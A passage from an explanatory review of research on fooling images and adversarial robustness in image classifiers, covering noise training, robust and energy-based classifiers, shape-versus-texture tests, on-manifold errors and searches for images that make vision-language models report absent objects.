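Salvatore and colleagues' measurement shows that a confident image lies within reach of almost any patch of static. It does not establish their stronger conclusion, that a class's confident region fills nearly all of image space. Random static already varies evenly in every direction, and the search stops as soon as it reaches the threshold, so the spread of the collected images may simply come from their starting points. In a similar experiment with CLIP, a string of random letters gave as high a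 dimension as a meaningful caption, which also suggests that the measure depends little on the concept.

### Lowering confidence on fooling images and noise

Nguyen and colleagues made the first attempt to remove these regions in 2014. They put 9,000 fooling images into a 1,001st ImageNet class, about seven times the usual number for a class, and retrained the network. The median confidence reached by new searches with the CPPN encoding then fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. On MNIST, they repeated the procedure for 15 rounds, adding new fooling images each time until these made up a quarter of the training set, but the searches still reached 99.99% confidence.

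They suspected that CPPN images are easier to tell from photographs than from handwritten digits. In a further test that supports this, the retrained ImageNet network put 45 of 70 recognisable Picbreeder pictures into the fooling class, although it had never seen CPPN images like them. It had learned to detect the style of CPPN images, so its low confidence on new CPPN images may not extend to other images unlike photographs.

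Hein and colleagues used noise instead, and required low confidence without adding a class. Half of each training batch was smoothed noise, made from random values or from photographs with their pixels shuffled. For each noise image z, they added a penalty equal to the logarithm of the highest class probability, which is smallest when all classes are equally likely. In a stricter version called ACET, the penalty applies to the worst image near z:

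max over ‖u − z‖ ≤ ε of max_k log p(k | u).

Here no pixel value may change by more than ε = 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1. The table gives the average confidence, in per cent, of three networks trained on CIFAR-10. Confidence cannot be lower than 10 because there are ten classes. For the last row, a search adjusted each noise image within the limit ε to raise the confidence.

| Images | Ordinary training | Noise penalty | ACET |
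|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test photographs | 94.9 | 94.6 | 94.8 |
| Photographs from CIFAR-100 | 76.4 | 76.1 | 76.4 |
| House numbers | 80.0 | 32.7 | 26.3 |
| Noise | 82.5 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Noise after a search | 100.0 | 98.5 | 11.2 |

When training lowers confidence only on noise samples, a search still finds confident images near them. ACET lowers confidence throughout the neighbourhood of each sample. The error rate on test photographs was 8.87% with ordinary training and 8.44% with ACET, so confidence on noise can change a great deal while the classification of photographs hardly changes. This fits the view that a network's confident labels for noise may have little to do with what it has learned about objects.

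On CIFAR-10, searches that started from noise produced images that did not resemble any of the ten classes, with or without ACET. But the absence of cats after ACET is not evidence that the network lacked their structure. ACET had lowered confidence in the same neighbourhoods that the searches covered, so a faint cat drawn over noise would have lost its score too. Noise training is therefore not a clean test of whether far-off regions hide structure, even though noise contains no objects to learn from.

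ACET also does not remove all far-off regions of high confidence. In the scaling experiment, the median factor for CIFAR-10 rose from 8.1 to 45.3, but confidence still eventually reached 99.9%. For a network trained on house numbers, half the scaled noise images still had confidence above 95% after clipping.

### Objects from robust classifiers

Robust classifiers gave the first striking pictures from a search without a generator. They come from adversarial training, which chooses the weights to minimise

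E[max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(x + δ, y)],

where L is the usual classification loss for a photograph x with label y. For each photograph, the program first looks for the small change δ that does the most damage, then adjusts the weights so that the network classifies the altered photograph correctly. Nothing in this procedure directly lowers confidence on static.

In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* (2019), Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 this way on ImageNet and ran gradient ascent on the pixels, with no blur, smoothness penalty or generator. This produced recognisable objects of many classes, and the published examples are random samples. The classifier labelled only 45% of photographs correctly, so a network can produce good pictures without being an accurate classifier.

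The images made by Santurkar and colleagues scored better than those of BigGAN, a leading generator at the time, on one standard measure and much worse on another. Their Inception score, which is higher when another network labels the images confidently and the images cover many classes, was 259.0 against BigGAN's 233.1. Their FID, where lower is better, was 36.0 against 7.4. Santurkar and colleagues suggest that their images are in effect adversarial examples, which other networks also tend to label confidently. The Inception score is therefore poor evidence of realism here.

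The search also had help from its starting image. Each run began with a random draw from a Gaussian distribution fitted to small copies of the class's own photographs, which supplies typical colours and a rough layout. But ascent also worked from hand-drawn sketches and from photographs of other classes. Those photographs contained nothing of the target class, so the target class's features must have come from the classifier.

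When Santurkar and colleagues trained a robust classifier only to tell horses from zebras, with a limit on the change to each pixel, it appeared to associate horses with blue sky, and the search failed to turn zebras into convincing horses. A search using a generator might well have produced a horse anyway. A free search on a robust classifier can therefore reveal gaps in what the classifier has learned that a strong image prior would hide.

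Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) found in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* that a robust network's internal representation is approximately invertible, meaning one can recover roughly the original image from it. By contrast, Mahendran and Vedaldi recovered a scrambled monkey and spoonbill from an ordinary network.

Robust training may do more than uncover what ordinary classifiers have already learned about whole objects, because it changes what a network can rely on in photographs. If a faint pattern no longer gives a dependable answer, the network has to use something larger or more visible. The DiG-IN comparison of two transformers suggested that robust training does increase reliance on shape. The pictures show that training on labels alone can teach a network a good deal of structure, but they are weak evidence that an ordinary network has learned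 the same structure.

### Local robustness or low confidence far away

Adversarial training and low-confidence training change different things, and Augustin, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability*, compared them directly. Their method, RATIO, adds the two objectives together:

E[max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε_i of L(x + δ, y)] + λ E[max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε_o of L(z + δ, uniform)].

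The second term trains the network to give all classes equal probability on and around unrelated images z, which for CIFAR-10 came from a large collection of tiny pictures instead of noise. The table compares networks on CIFAR-10, with results in per cent. "Accuracy under attack" is the accuracy when an attack can change each image by a length of up to 0.5. The last column is the chance that a test photograph gets a higher confidence than an unrelated image that a search has altered to raise its confidence. Outlier exposure lowers confidence on the unrelated images without searching around them, and JEM-0 is an energy-based classifier, explained below.

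| Training | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Mean confidence on unrelated images | Test photograph scores higher after search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.2 | 0.0 | 62.0 | 1.6 |
| Outlier exposure | 96.4 | 0.0 | 31.9 | 8.7 |
| ACET | 94.1 | 52.3 | 39.1 | 81.9 |
| JEM-0 | 92.8 | 40.5 | 69.7 | 14.6 |
| Adversarial | 90.8 | 70.4 | 55.8 | 57.4 |
| RATIO | 93.5 | 70.5 | 33.9 | 84.3 |

They then started from test photographs and changed the pixels to raise the confidence in a chosen class, staying within a fixed distance of the original and using no generator. The ordinary network became highly confident at once, although the image gained only fine noise. Adversarial training and RATIO did about equally well, and both produced features such as pointed ears, wheels and antlers. The features were weaker with ACET and JEM-0, and JEM-0's pictures had many artefacts.

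Picture quality follows accuracy under attack much more closely than it follows confidence on unrelated images. Adversarial training left confidence on such images almost as high as before, yet its pictures were as good as RATIO's, so the objects did not appear because far-off class regions had been removed. RATIO did improve the match between confidence and content. In searches that started from unrelated images, the adversarially trained network became confident before any clear class features were visible, while RATIO usually became confident only after they were.

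ACET is a partial exception because it produced some class features without adversarial training on photographs of its own classes. But it became fairly robust on those photographs as a side effect. This version of ACET had also learned to tell its ten classes from pictures of many other things, and it could have learned something about the structure of those classes by doing so.

Researchers still disagree about why the gradients of robust classifiers look meaningful. *MAGIC* (2022) describes two competing proposals: adversarial training makes the network learn higher-level features, or it keeps the gradients closer to the natural-image manifold. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) supports a version of the second. It reports that gradients look meaningful when a classifier is accurate and moderately robust to changes that lead away from realistic images, but not when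 this robustness is very weak or excessive. That would explain why a classifier's pictures may stop improving as it becomes more robust.

In *On The Relationship Between Data Manifolds and Adversarial Examples* (2023), Geyer, Bell and colleagues tested whether meaningful gradients are enough to make a classifier robust. They projected MNIST digits onto a small number of directions, so that they knew the manifold exactly, and penalised a network when its gradients pointed away from the manifold. This aligned the gradients with the manifold slightly better than adversarial training did. The network resisted one-step attacks somewhat better than before but remained vulnerable to multi-step attacks. The experiment was small and used simple data, but it suggests that a search can still fool a network whose gradients look realistic.

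### Robust classifiers compared with people

Changes that fool robust classifiers can affect people too. The forum essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes an experiment by Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, who altered photographs by a distance of up to 30 to change a robust network's label. Two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart. People who saw the altered images briefly also tended to change their answers, but random changes of the same size had no effect. Work from 2025 extended this kind of control to responses in monkeys' visual cortex.

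More recent results show how far the agreement still falls short. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, searched for images on which two robust ImageNet classifiers disagree. With A and B as the classes assigned to classifiers f and g, they minimised

−log p_f(A | x) − log p_g(B | x),

which is small only when f is confident of A and g is confident of B. They searched over the inputs of BigGAN without using gradients and made 1,008 images from pairs of eight classes, such as "lion" and "race car". Sixty people then chose between the two labels, with ten answers for each image.

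Each of the four classifiers matched people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time on the images made with it, while the majority answer of other people matched 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The classifiers had to average about 50%, because on every image a person agrees with exactly one of the two classifiers used to make it. The design allowed some classifiers to do better than others, but none did noticeably better. In a fairer comparison, 17 other robust classifiers that had no part in making the images agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The search selected images on which robust classifiers disagree, so these figures overstate the disagreement on ordinary photographs.

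Searches can still find fooling images for robust classifiers. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020) searched over pixels for images on which two robust classifiers disagreed, and Reznik and colleagues report that people often could not recognise the results. Those networks were trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Salvatore and colleagues found that networks with smaller confident regions, by their measure, tend to be more robust. But even the most robust of the 18 networks had confident regions of far higher dimension than sets of real photographs. Images from those regions looked somewhat like their class only for the few classes with the smallest regions.

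*Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) uses robust classifiers to guide diffusion models in generating images.

### Reading p(x) from the logits

In 2014, Nguyen and colleagues had no usable estimate of p(x). An energy-based classifier gets one from the logits it already has. Dai, Lu and Wu (2014), in *Generative Modeling of Convolutional Neural Networks*, worked out an early version. Grathwohl and colleagues (2020) developed the idea in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model and You Should Treat It Like One*. In its simplest form, the joint probability of an image and a label is proportional to exp(a_y(x)), where a_y is the logit. Summing over the labels gives

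p(x) ∝ Σ_j exp(a_j(x)),

and dividing the joint probability by this sum gives the ordinary softmax. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 and logits of 12, 11 and 10 lead to the same class probabilities, but the second image counts as e^10, or about 22,000, times as probable.

Training on labels alone does not make this p(x) meaningful. As Dai and colleagues point out, one can add any function g(x) to all the logits at once without changing a single class probability. The sum above is then multiplied by e^(g(x)), so p(x) could be almost anything. The same freedom matters for activation maximisation, because every logit satisfies

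a_c(x) = log p(c | x) + log Σ_j exp(a_j(x)).

A search on the logit raises both terms, but training on labels never determines the second. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) cites a 2021 result by Srinivas and Fleuret that one can alter a standard classifier's gradients arbitrarily without affecting its loss or accuracy. Adding a suitable g(x) to every logit alters the logit gradients in this way. A search on the log-probability avoids this particular problem because g(x) cancels.

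Energy-based training tries to fix the second term by training the logits to reflect how probable an image is. If it succeeded, the classifier would act as its own image prior, and maximizing a logit would be a constrained search. Dai and colleagues trained AlexNet both to predict labels and to score photographs of a class above photographs of other classes. Doing this before ordinary training lowered the error rate from 40.7% to 39.6%. But all the comparison images were photographs, so this training did not directly lower the scores of static.

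Grathwohl and colleagues made a stronger claim about their version, JEM. They said that it does not confidently label nonsensical images and that natural image properties emerge instead. Augustin and colleagues could not confirm this when they tested the published JEM-0 network. It was more confident on unrelated images than an ordinary network was, and after a search, a test photograph scored higher than an unrelated image only 14.6% of the time. They were promoting a rival method and tested JEM-0 only on CIFAR-10, but the gap is large. For this network at least, estimating p(x) did not prevent confident labels far from photographs.

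### Patterns that people cannot see

An unrecognisable image could also contain real evidence for its class that people can't see. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas et al., 2019) proposed this for adversarial examples, arguing that photographs contain faint patterns, called non-robust features, that help predict the label but that small changes to the pixels can overturn. Training rewards a classifier for using any pattern that predicts the label, visible or not.

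*Ironing Out the Squiggles* summarises their main experiment. They altered each training photograph slightly until a network gave it a different label, then trained a new network on the altered photographs with the new labels. A picture that still looked like a bird to a person might be labelled "bicycle", so only the slight alterations connected the images with their labels. Yet the new network performed well on unaltered photographs with their correct labels. The alterations must therefore contain patterns that also occur in real photographs and predict their correct labels.

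Under this explanation, unlike missing structure or far-off class regions, the classifier may have learned more about the class than people can see, and the patterns it has learned affect its answers on ordinary photographs as well as far from them. This explains why the same images often fool separately trained networks, since the networks learn from the same data. It also fits the results of robust training better than far-off regions do. Adversarial training makes faint patterns unreliable, which should leave visible features in the search results and lower accuracy somewhat, even if confidence on unrelated images stays high. All of this happened in the comparison on CIFAR-10.

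Hidden patterns may not account for every fooling image. The experiment used small changes to photographs, so it doesn't show that nearly white or nearly black images contain the same patterns, or enough of them to justify 99% confidence. Errors can also arise without hidden patterns. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes an artificial task from Gilmer and colleagues, in which a network had to distinguish points on two spheres, one of radius 1 and the other of radius 1.3. The network made no mistakes on 10 million random points, yet its boundary was wrong along most of its axes, so misclassified points existed on both spheres. The two classes differ only in radius, so the errors came from the difficulty of placing a boundary exactly in a space with many dimensions.

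Restricting the search to realistic images with an image prior does not rule out invisible changes, partly because non-robust features also occur in real photographs.

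## Testing for missing structure on realistic images

Mistakes on realistic images, or on-manifold errors, are the most direct evidence about missing structure. If a classifier labels a photograph of a spotted sofa "jaguar", a far-off class region cannot be the cause, because those regions contain only images unlike any photograph. But a mistake counts as evidence only if the classifier would have avoided it by using the object's structure. A classifier may mislabel a dark photograph of a jaguar even though it has learned the animal's shape.

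Researchers have looked for these errors by removing some of the structure from photographs, and by using a generator to search for realistic images that a classifier gets wrong. Altered photographs are easier to interpret because the experimenter knows what is missing, but they are less realistic.

### A classifier that cannot use arrangement

A classifier can do surprisingly well on ImageNet without any knowledge of whole objects. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, modified a ResNet-50 so that each of its features depends only on a small square of the image, 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide. The resulting network, a BagNet, scores every square separately and averages the scores:

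a_c(x) = (1/P) Σ_p w_c · h(x_p),

where x_p is one of the P squares, h(x_p) holds its 2,048 features, and w_c holds the weights for class c. The sum is the same whatever order the squares come in, so a BagNet cannot use the arrangement of parts that lie in different squares.

With 33-pixel squares, each covering about 2% of the image, the network's top five guesses included the correct label for 87.6% of ImageNet photographs. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) reports 92.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50. With 17-pixel squares, the network reached 80.5%, about the same as AlexNet, so AlexNet's accuracy is not evidence that it had learned whole objects.

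The squares with the highest scores explain some of the BagNets' errors. These networks often recognise a tench, a large fish, by fingers against a greenish background, because people in ImageNet photographs hold the fish up. They identify book jackets mainly by the text on the cover, and so confuse them with printed T-shirts. Brendel and Bethge also point out that five loose wheels would give such a model more evidence for a bicycle than a photograph of a real bicycle would. Extra fox ears raised AlexNet's score in a similar way in the repeated-parts test.

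An ordinary classifier might still use arrangement even though it could manage without it. To check, Brendel and Bethge replaced separate patches of a photograph with their average colour, one at a time and then all together. If the parts contribute independently, the drops in the score add up:

a(x) − a(x + Σ_i δ_i) = Σ_i [a(x) − a(x + δ_i)],

where δ_i is the change that covers patch i. If covering an eye costs 2 points and covering a muzzle costs 3, covering both should then cost 5. If part of the score depends on how the eye and muzzle sit together, covering either one already loses that part, so covering both costs less than 5. VGG-16 showed little interaction between parts more than 30 pixels apart. Deeper and more accurate networks showed more.

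VGG-16 also kept most of its accuracy, 79.4% compared with 90.1%, on versions of the photographs that preserved local textures but scrambled the overall shape. This result is weaker than it looks because the search that produced the scrambled images may have left patterns that VGG-16 responds to and people cannot see. The search matches statistics of a network's internal activations, and that network was probably a VGG too, since the method is known to work poorly with ResNets. The experiment with covered patches doesn't have this problem.

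### A cat with an elephant's skin

Geirhos and colleagues tested whether people and classifiers recognize objects by shape or by texture. They used style transfer, which redraws one image with the textures of another, to make 1,280 pictures, such as a cat with elephant skin. People and classifiers then assigned each picture to one of 16 categories. Among the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time. The classifiers, all designed between 2012 and 2015, chose it less often: 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16.

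The cause was mainly the training data. Geirhos and colleagues redrew all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label, and trained a new ResNet-50 on these images. It chose the shape 81% of the time. It also had the correct label in its top five for 82.6% of ordinary photographs, although it had never trained on any. The original ResNet-50 could therefore have learned to use shape, but training on ordinary ImageNet photographs did little to encourage this. The jaguar argument also depends on this point about training.

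However, a classifier with a preference for texture may still have learned something about shape. Suppose the outline adds 3 points to "cat" and the skin adds 4 points to "elephant". The classifier will output "elephant", even though its cat score depends heavily on shape.

### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, raise this objection and find other faults in the experiment. The borrowed textures included colours and pieces of outline. They also filled the background, so the texture class took up more of the picture than the shape class. Human participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have steered them towards shape.

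Their own test removes one cue at a time and measures how much accuracy remains. They cut photographs into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the tiles to disrupt the overall shape, or used a 6 by 6 grid to break up local shapes as well. They smoothed fine texture with a filter that preserves strong edges, and removed colour by converting the photographs to greyscale. Twenty people took the same test, seeing each image for 200 milliseconds. The table gives accuracy as a percentage of accuracy on the unaltered photographs.

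| | 3 by 3 shuffle | 6 by 6 shuffle | Texture smoothed | Greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
| Vision transformer | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
| CLIP transformer | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional classifiers rely mainly on local shape and have no built-in bias towards texture. This corrects the 2018 account, but it doesn't show that the classifiers use whole objects. The ResNet-50 with basic training kept 83% of its accuracy after the 3 by 3 shuffle, so it could usually classify an image without its overall arrangement.

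But people kept even more, and they know what whole objects look like. A classifier may also have learned how the parts are arranged and not need that knowledge when the parts are clear enough. High accuracy after shuffling is therefore weak evidence for missing structure.

The fall to 27.6% is also hard to interpret. In a 6 by 6 grid, each tile is about 37 pixels wide, so roughly 98% of 33-pixel squares cross a seam. Even a classifier limited to squares of that size could therefore lose much of its accuracy because of the seams. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that shuffling adds block-like edges, and that some pretrained models may have an advantage because their training included similar alterations.

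The difference between the two ResNet-50s is more informative, because they share an architecture. The modern version trained for longer, with stronger regularisation and more varied alterations of the photographs, and kept more than twice as much accuracy as the older one after the 6 by 6 shuffle. The type of image also matters, since networks trained on satellite pictures relied more on texture and those trained on medical images relied more on colour.

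### Two animals from the same pieces

A stronger test would make arrangement the only thing that separates the classes. Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, made 72 pairs of pictures in which the same 16 square pieces form, for example, a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in the other. A diffusion model draws both at once. At each step it predicts the noise for the wolf in the current image z and for the elephant in the rearranged image Πz, and the program combines the predictions:

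ε = ε(z, "wolf") + Π⁻¹ ε(Πz, "elephant").

Π⁻¹ puts the pieces of the second prediction back in their original places. Removing this combined noise makes the image look more like both animals.

A model gets credit only if it labels both pictures in a pair correctly. There are nine animals to choose from, so guessing succeeds about once in 81 pairs, or 1.2% of the time. Doshi and colleagues tested 86 models, including these:

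| Model | ImageNet photographs labelled correctly (%) | Pairs with both pictures correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BagNet, 33-pixel squares | 61.3 | 5.5 |
| Vision transformer trained on class labels | 76.4 | 23.6 |
| DINOv2, trained without labels | 84.1 | 61.1 |
| SigLIP, trained on images with captions | 75.0 | 77.8 |

An ordinary ResNet-50 got 16.7% of the pairs right, while the best models came close to the human score. SigLIP and the transformer trained on class labels have nearly the same ImageNet accuracy, so ImageNet accuracy is a poor guide to whether a model can use arrangement. The BagNet's low score is an important control because it means the edges where neighbouring pieces meet are not enough to identify the answer.

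Training on stylised images, or against worst-case changes, made models rely more on shape than on texture but barely improved their scores on these pairs. Robust training may therefore increase reliance on shape mostly by weakening the use of texture, without making the classifier much more sensitive to how parts fit together.

The pictures resemble black paintings on a grey background, so the comparison may favour models trained on varied images from the web, which probably include many more paintings than ImageNet does. Doshi and colleagues partly answer this objection by comparing the internal activations that different pictures produce. In the ResNet-50, pictures of two different animals made from the same pieces produced more similar activations than two pictures of the same animal made from different pieces, right up to the last layer. In the later layers of EVA-CLIP, another model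 trained with captions, the two pictures of the same animal produced the more similar activations. All the pictures have the same painted style, so unfamiliarity with paintings doesn't easily explain the difference.

Doshi and colleagues also found where DINOv2 combines the pieces. The model divides an image into small patches, and its layers pass information between them. When they limited a middle layer to exchanges between patches at most two steps apart, the score on the pairs fell sharply. Blocking only the short exchanges had little effect. The transformer trained on class labels depended less on long exchanges.

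Missing structure therefore looks like a real fault of many classifiers trained only on ImageNet labels, but it is not a general property of vision models. A score of 16.7% is still well above chance, though.

### Searching for realistic mistakes

Shuffling tiles tests a structure that the experimenter has chosen in advance. A search can find errors that nobody thought to look for. Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017), in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, trained a generator G on photographs or handwritten digits, along with a second network I that estimates the code for a given image. Starting from an image x that classifier f labels correctly, they looked for

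x* = G(z*), where z* = argmin ‖z − I(x)‖ subject to f(G(z)) ≠ f(x).

The program searches for the image that gets a different label and whose code is nearest to I(x). It tries random codes at increasing distances from I(x) until the label changes. Because it uses no gradients, it is less likely than most searches to find a faint pattern tuned to the classifier's weights.

Dimming the vertical stroke of a 5 was enough to make LeNet, a digit classifier, label it a 3. For a network that separated churches from towers, the search sharpened roofs, narrowed buildings and turned a tree into a tower. In that last case the label may well have changed because the picture now contained a tower. A generator can draw a true member of the other class, and the new label is then correct. Zhao and colleagues assume that small changes to the code preserve the class, and acknowledge that larger changes sometimes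 do not.

Their small study with people doesn't settle the matter. Participants judged that 71% of the altered digits for LeNet looked handwritten, but they weren't asked which digit they saw. The method needs human labels like those Reznik and colleagues later collected.

Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues (2017), in *The Robust Manifold Defense*, searched for two codes at once. With L measuring how much the classifier's outputs differ, they maximised

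L(f(G(z)), f(G(z′))) subject to ‖G(z) − G(z′)‖ being small.

If two nearly identical pictures get different labels, at least one label is probably wrong, whatever the pictures show. Ambiguous pictures are an exception. A version of this attack reduced the accuracy of DefenseGAN on handwritten digits to 3%, compared with 55% under an earlier attack. DefenseGAN is a defence that replaces every input with the closest image its generator can produce before classifying it. Passing images through a generator therefore does not remove the classifier's errors.

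However, these pairs are poor evidence of missing structure, because two nearly identical pictures contain the same parts in the same places. Jalal and colleagues also stress that the search does not guarantee that either picture is close to a real image, so the classifier may be reacting to a flaw in the generated image that no photograph would contain.

### On-manifold errors as ordinary errors

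Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, avoided both problems by making a dataset whose manifold they knew exactly. It consists of the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts, which a program shifts, shears, scales and rotates within set limits. The search could change only these transformations, not the letter or font, so every image it produced belonged to the dataset and had a known true label.

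They also gave a definition for the general case. A changed image x̃ counts as an on-manifold error for label y only if

f(x̃) ≠ y and p(y | x̃) > p(y′ | x̃) for every other label y′,

where p is the true probability of each label. The second condition excludes a church that has become a tower. For real images nobody knows p, so Stutz and colleagues trained a separate generator for each class as an approximation.

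Classifiers made on-manifold errors, though these were much harder to find than ordinary adversarial examples. The errors also became rarer as the classifiers trained on more images and made fewer mistakes on the test set. Stutz and colleagues conclude that on-manifold errors are ordinary generalisation errors, the kind that a large enough test set would contain. Training on them also reduced test error, most clearly for the letters.

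More training data made almost no difference to ordinary adversarial examples, in which every pixel can change. When Stutz and colleagues searched the manifold for the image closest to one of these examples, they nearly always got the original letter back, which means the attack had moved the image almost straight off the manifold. Errors on and off the manifold can therefore vary independently.

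This work used small classifiers and small images, at most 56 by 48 pixels. On CelebA's faces, most of the supposed on-manifold errors were not very realistic because the generators were not good enough. On-manifold errors can also have causes other than missing structure. A classifier that fails on a tilted A may have learned how the three strokes meet but trained on too few tilted letters.

### Small steps off the manifold

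In *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021) propose an explanation for these small steps off the manifold. Early in training, the boundary between two classes moves very close to the manifold. Training then bends the boundary into shallow dimples, just deep enough to put each training image on the correct side. A correctly classified photograph can therefore lie so close to a boundary that a small change off the manifold moves it across.

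With invented numbers, let u be a picture's position along the manifold, from a typical cat at −1 to a typical dog at +1, and let v be its distance off the manifold. Near the dog, suppose the classifier answers "dog" whenever

u + 10v > 0.

For the dog, u = 1 and v = 0. Changing the label along the manifold takes a move of 1, halfway to the cat, but a move of just over 0.1 off the manifold, in the negative v direction, also changes it. The steepest direction is almost entirely off the manifold too, so an attack that follows it makes a tiny change that looks like noise rather than part of a cat.

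This account differs from the explanation based on far-off class regions because it places the errors right beside photographs. It differs from missing structure because a classifier could label every photograph correctly, for good reasons, and still have dimples. Unlike non-robust features, the noise doesn't need to resemble anything in real photographs. The near-perpendicular steps that Stutz and colleagues measured fit this account well.

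Dimples also explain why a generator's flaws matter so much. A perfect generator would keep v at zero. If a flawed generator's pictures stray from zero by slightly more than 0.1, the classifier could mislabel a dog that still looks like a dog, and the researcher would wrongly count this as an on-manifold error. A mislabelled synthetic picture is therefore only tentative evidence of an on-manifold error, and needs a check that does not depend on the generator.

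### Pasting in a real object

One such check is to describe the suspicious feature in words and try it with ordinary photographs. Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, used BigGAN to draw patches that make a ResNet-50 give a chosen wrong label. They adjusted δ, a change to the activations inside the generator, to minimise

E[L(f(A(x, δ, t, l)), y)] + R(δ),

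where A places the patch in photograph x at location l after a random alteration t, and y is the target class. The average runs over many photographs, locations and alterations, so the patch can't depend on the details of any one image. The patch covers a sixteenth of the picture.

The penalty R makes the result easier to describe. It discourages high-frequency patterns and favours patches that look real and resemble a definite class other than the target. Without the last condition, the search could produce a picture of the target object. When Casper and colleagues used shrunken photographs of the target class as patches, the average confidence in that class was only 0.0024, so ordinary resemblance to the target explains little of a successful patch's effect.

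A patch that made the network label bees as flies contained coloured circles. The circles reminded Casper and colleagues of traffic lights, so they pasted a photograph of one into a photograph of a bee. The network labelled the original photograph "bee" with 55% confidence and the combined image "fly" with 97% confidence. Both source images were real photographs whose pixels no search had adjusted, so a flaw in BigGAN or an invisible pattern cannot explain the change.

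This example shows that the network can confidently label an image "fly" without using the insect's shape, since a traffic light has no wings or legs. The network may still use wings and legs when it classifies photographs of flies. The combined picture is also unusual, although both of its parts are real.

### Real photographs of absent objects

Another check is to find existing photographs that cause the same error. Augustin and colleagues did this for the spoons and bridges that CLIP mislabelled in their DiG-IN experiments. *DASH* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2025) automated the process for vision-language models, which answer written questions about images. For each of 380 kinds of object, it searched for pictures that did not contain the object but for which the model answered yes to a question such as "Can you see a leopard in this image?"

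For each object, a language model wrote 50 descriptions of scenes that might mislead without containing it. A diffusion model turned each description into a picture, and a search then adjusted the diffusion model's text input C to minimise

−log p("Yes" | q(C)) − log(1 − p_det(object | q(C))).

q(C) is the picture, and p_det is a separate object detector's confidence that the object is present. The first term rewards a wrong "yes", and the second discourages the search from drawing the object. This directly addresses the concern about true members of the class, although the detector is also a network and can be wrong.

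The program uses each synthetic picture only as a query, to retrieve 20 similar images from ReLAION-5B, a collection of billions of web images. It discards any image in which the detector gives the object even a low probability, and any for which the model correctly answers no. It then fetches 50 neighbours of each remaining image to see whether the error recurs, and groups the failures into clusters. Augustin and colleagues also compared the detector's decisions with human judgements.

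They ran the process on PaliGemma and two versions of LLaVA-NeXT. As a comparison, they searched the collection with the 50 written descriptions alone.

| Model | Images found with descriptions | Images found with optimised pictures | Clusters with descriptions | Clusters with optimised pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma | 99,300 | 221,700 | 1,892 | 3,895 |
| LLaVA-NeXT, Vicuna | 162,400 | 252,000 | 3,632 | 4,632 |
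| LLaVA-NeXT, Mistral | 78,500 | 133,800 | 2,001 | 3,229 |

In total they found about 950,000 images in more than 19,000 clusters. The optimised pictures led to 1.6 to 2.2 times as many images as the descriptions. Some of this advantage may come from searching for similar pictures with a picture instead of a sentence. But the optimised pictures also led to errors that the descriptions had not suggested. For "dam", the descriptions found waterfalls and stretches of water, while the pictures also led to sunsets, autumn leaves and cartoon frogs.

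Flaws in the diffusion model cannot explain these errors, because no search adjusted the retrieved images. Many of the images also misled seven other vision-language models, including the much larger Qwen2-VL-72B, so the errors are not limited to the models that Augustin and colleagues searched. Retraining PaliGemma on the images reduced the problem. But the counts are not error rates, because the program selected failures from billions of images. They also come from models available in early 2025, and newer models may differ.

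Some of the errors clearly come from associations between things that often appear together. Sheet music led to a false "yes" for a cello, and mountainsides led to one for a ptarmigan, a bird that lives on them. Similarly, a BagNet takes fingers as evidence for a tench.

PaliGemma also reported leopards in a cluster of photographs of beads. Unlike the spotted sofa, these beads have no leopard pattern that could explain the error. Augustin and colleagues suggest that it may come from "leopard beads", a different kind of bead that does have the pattern. If so, the model may have answered yes because of an association between words. The photographs show that PaliGemma does not need the animal's structure to report a leopard. Testing whether it uses that structure when a leopard is present would require removing parts from photographs of leopards.
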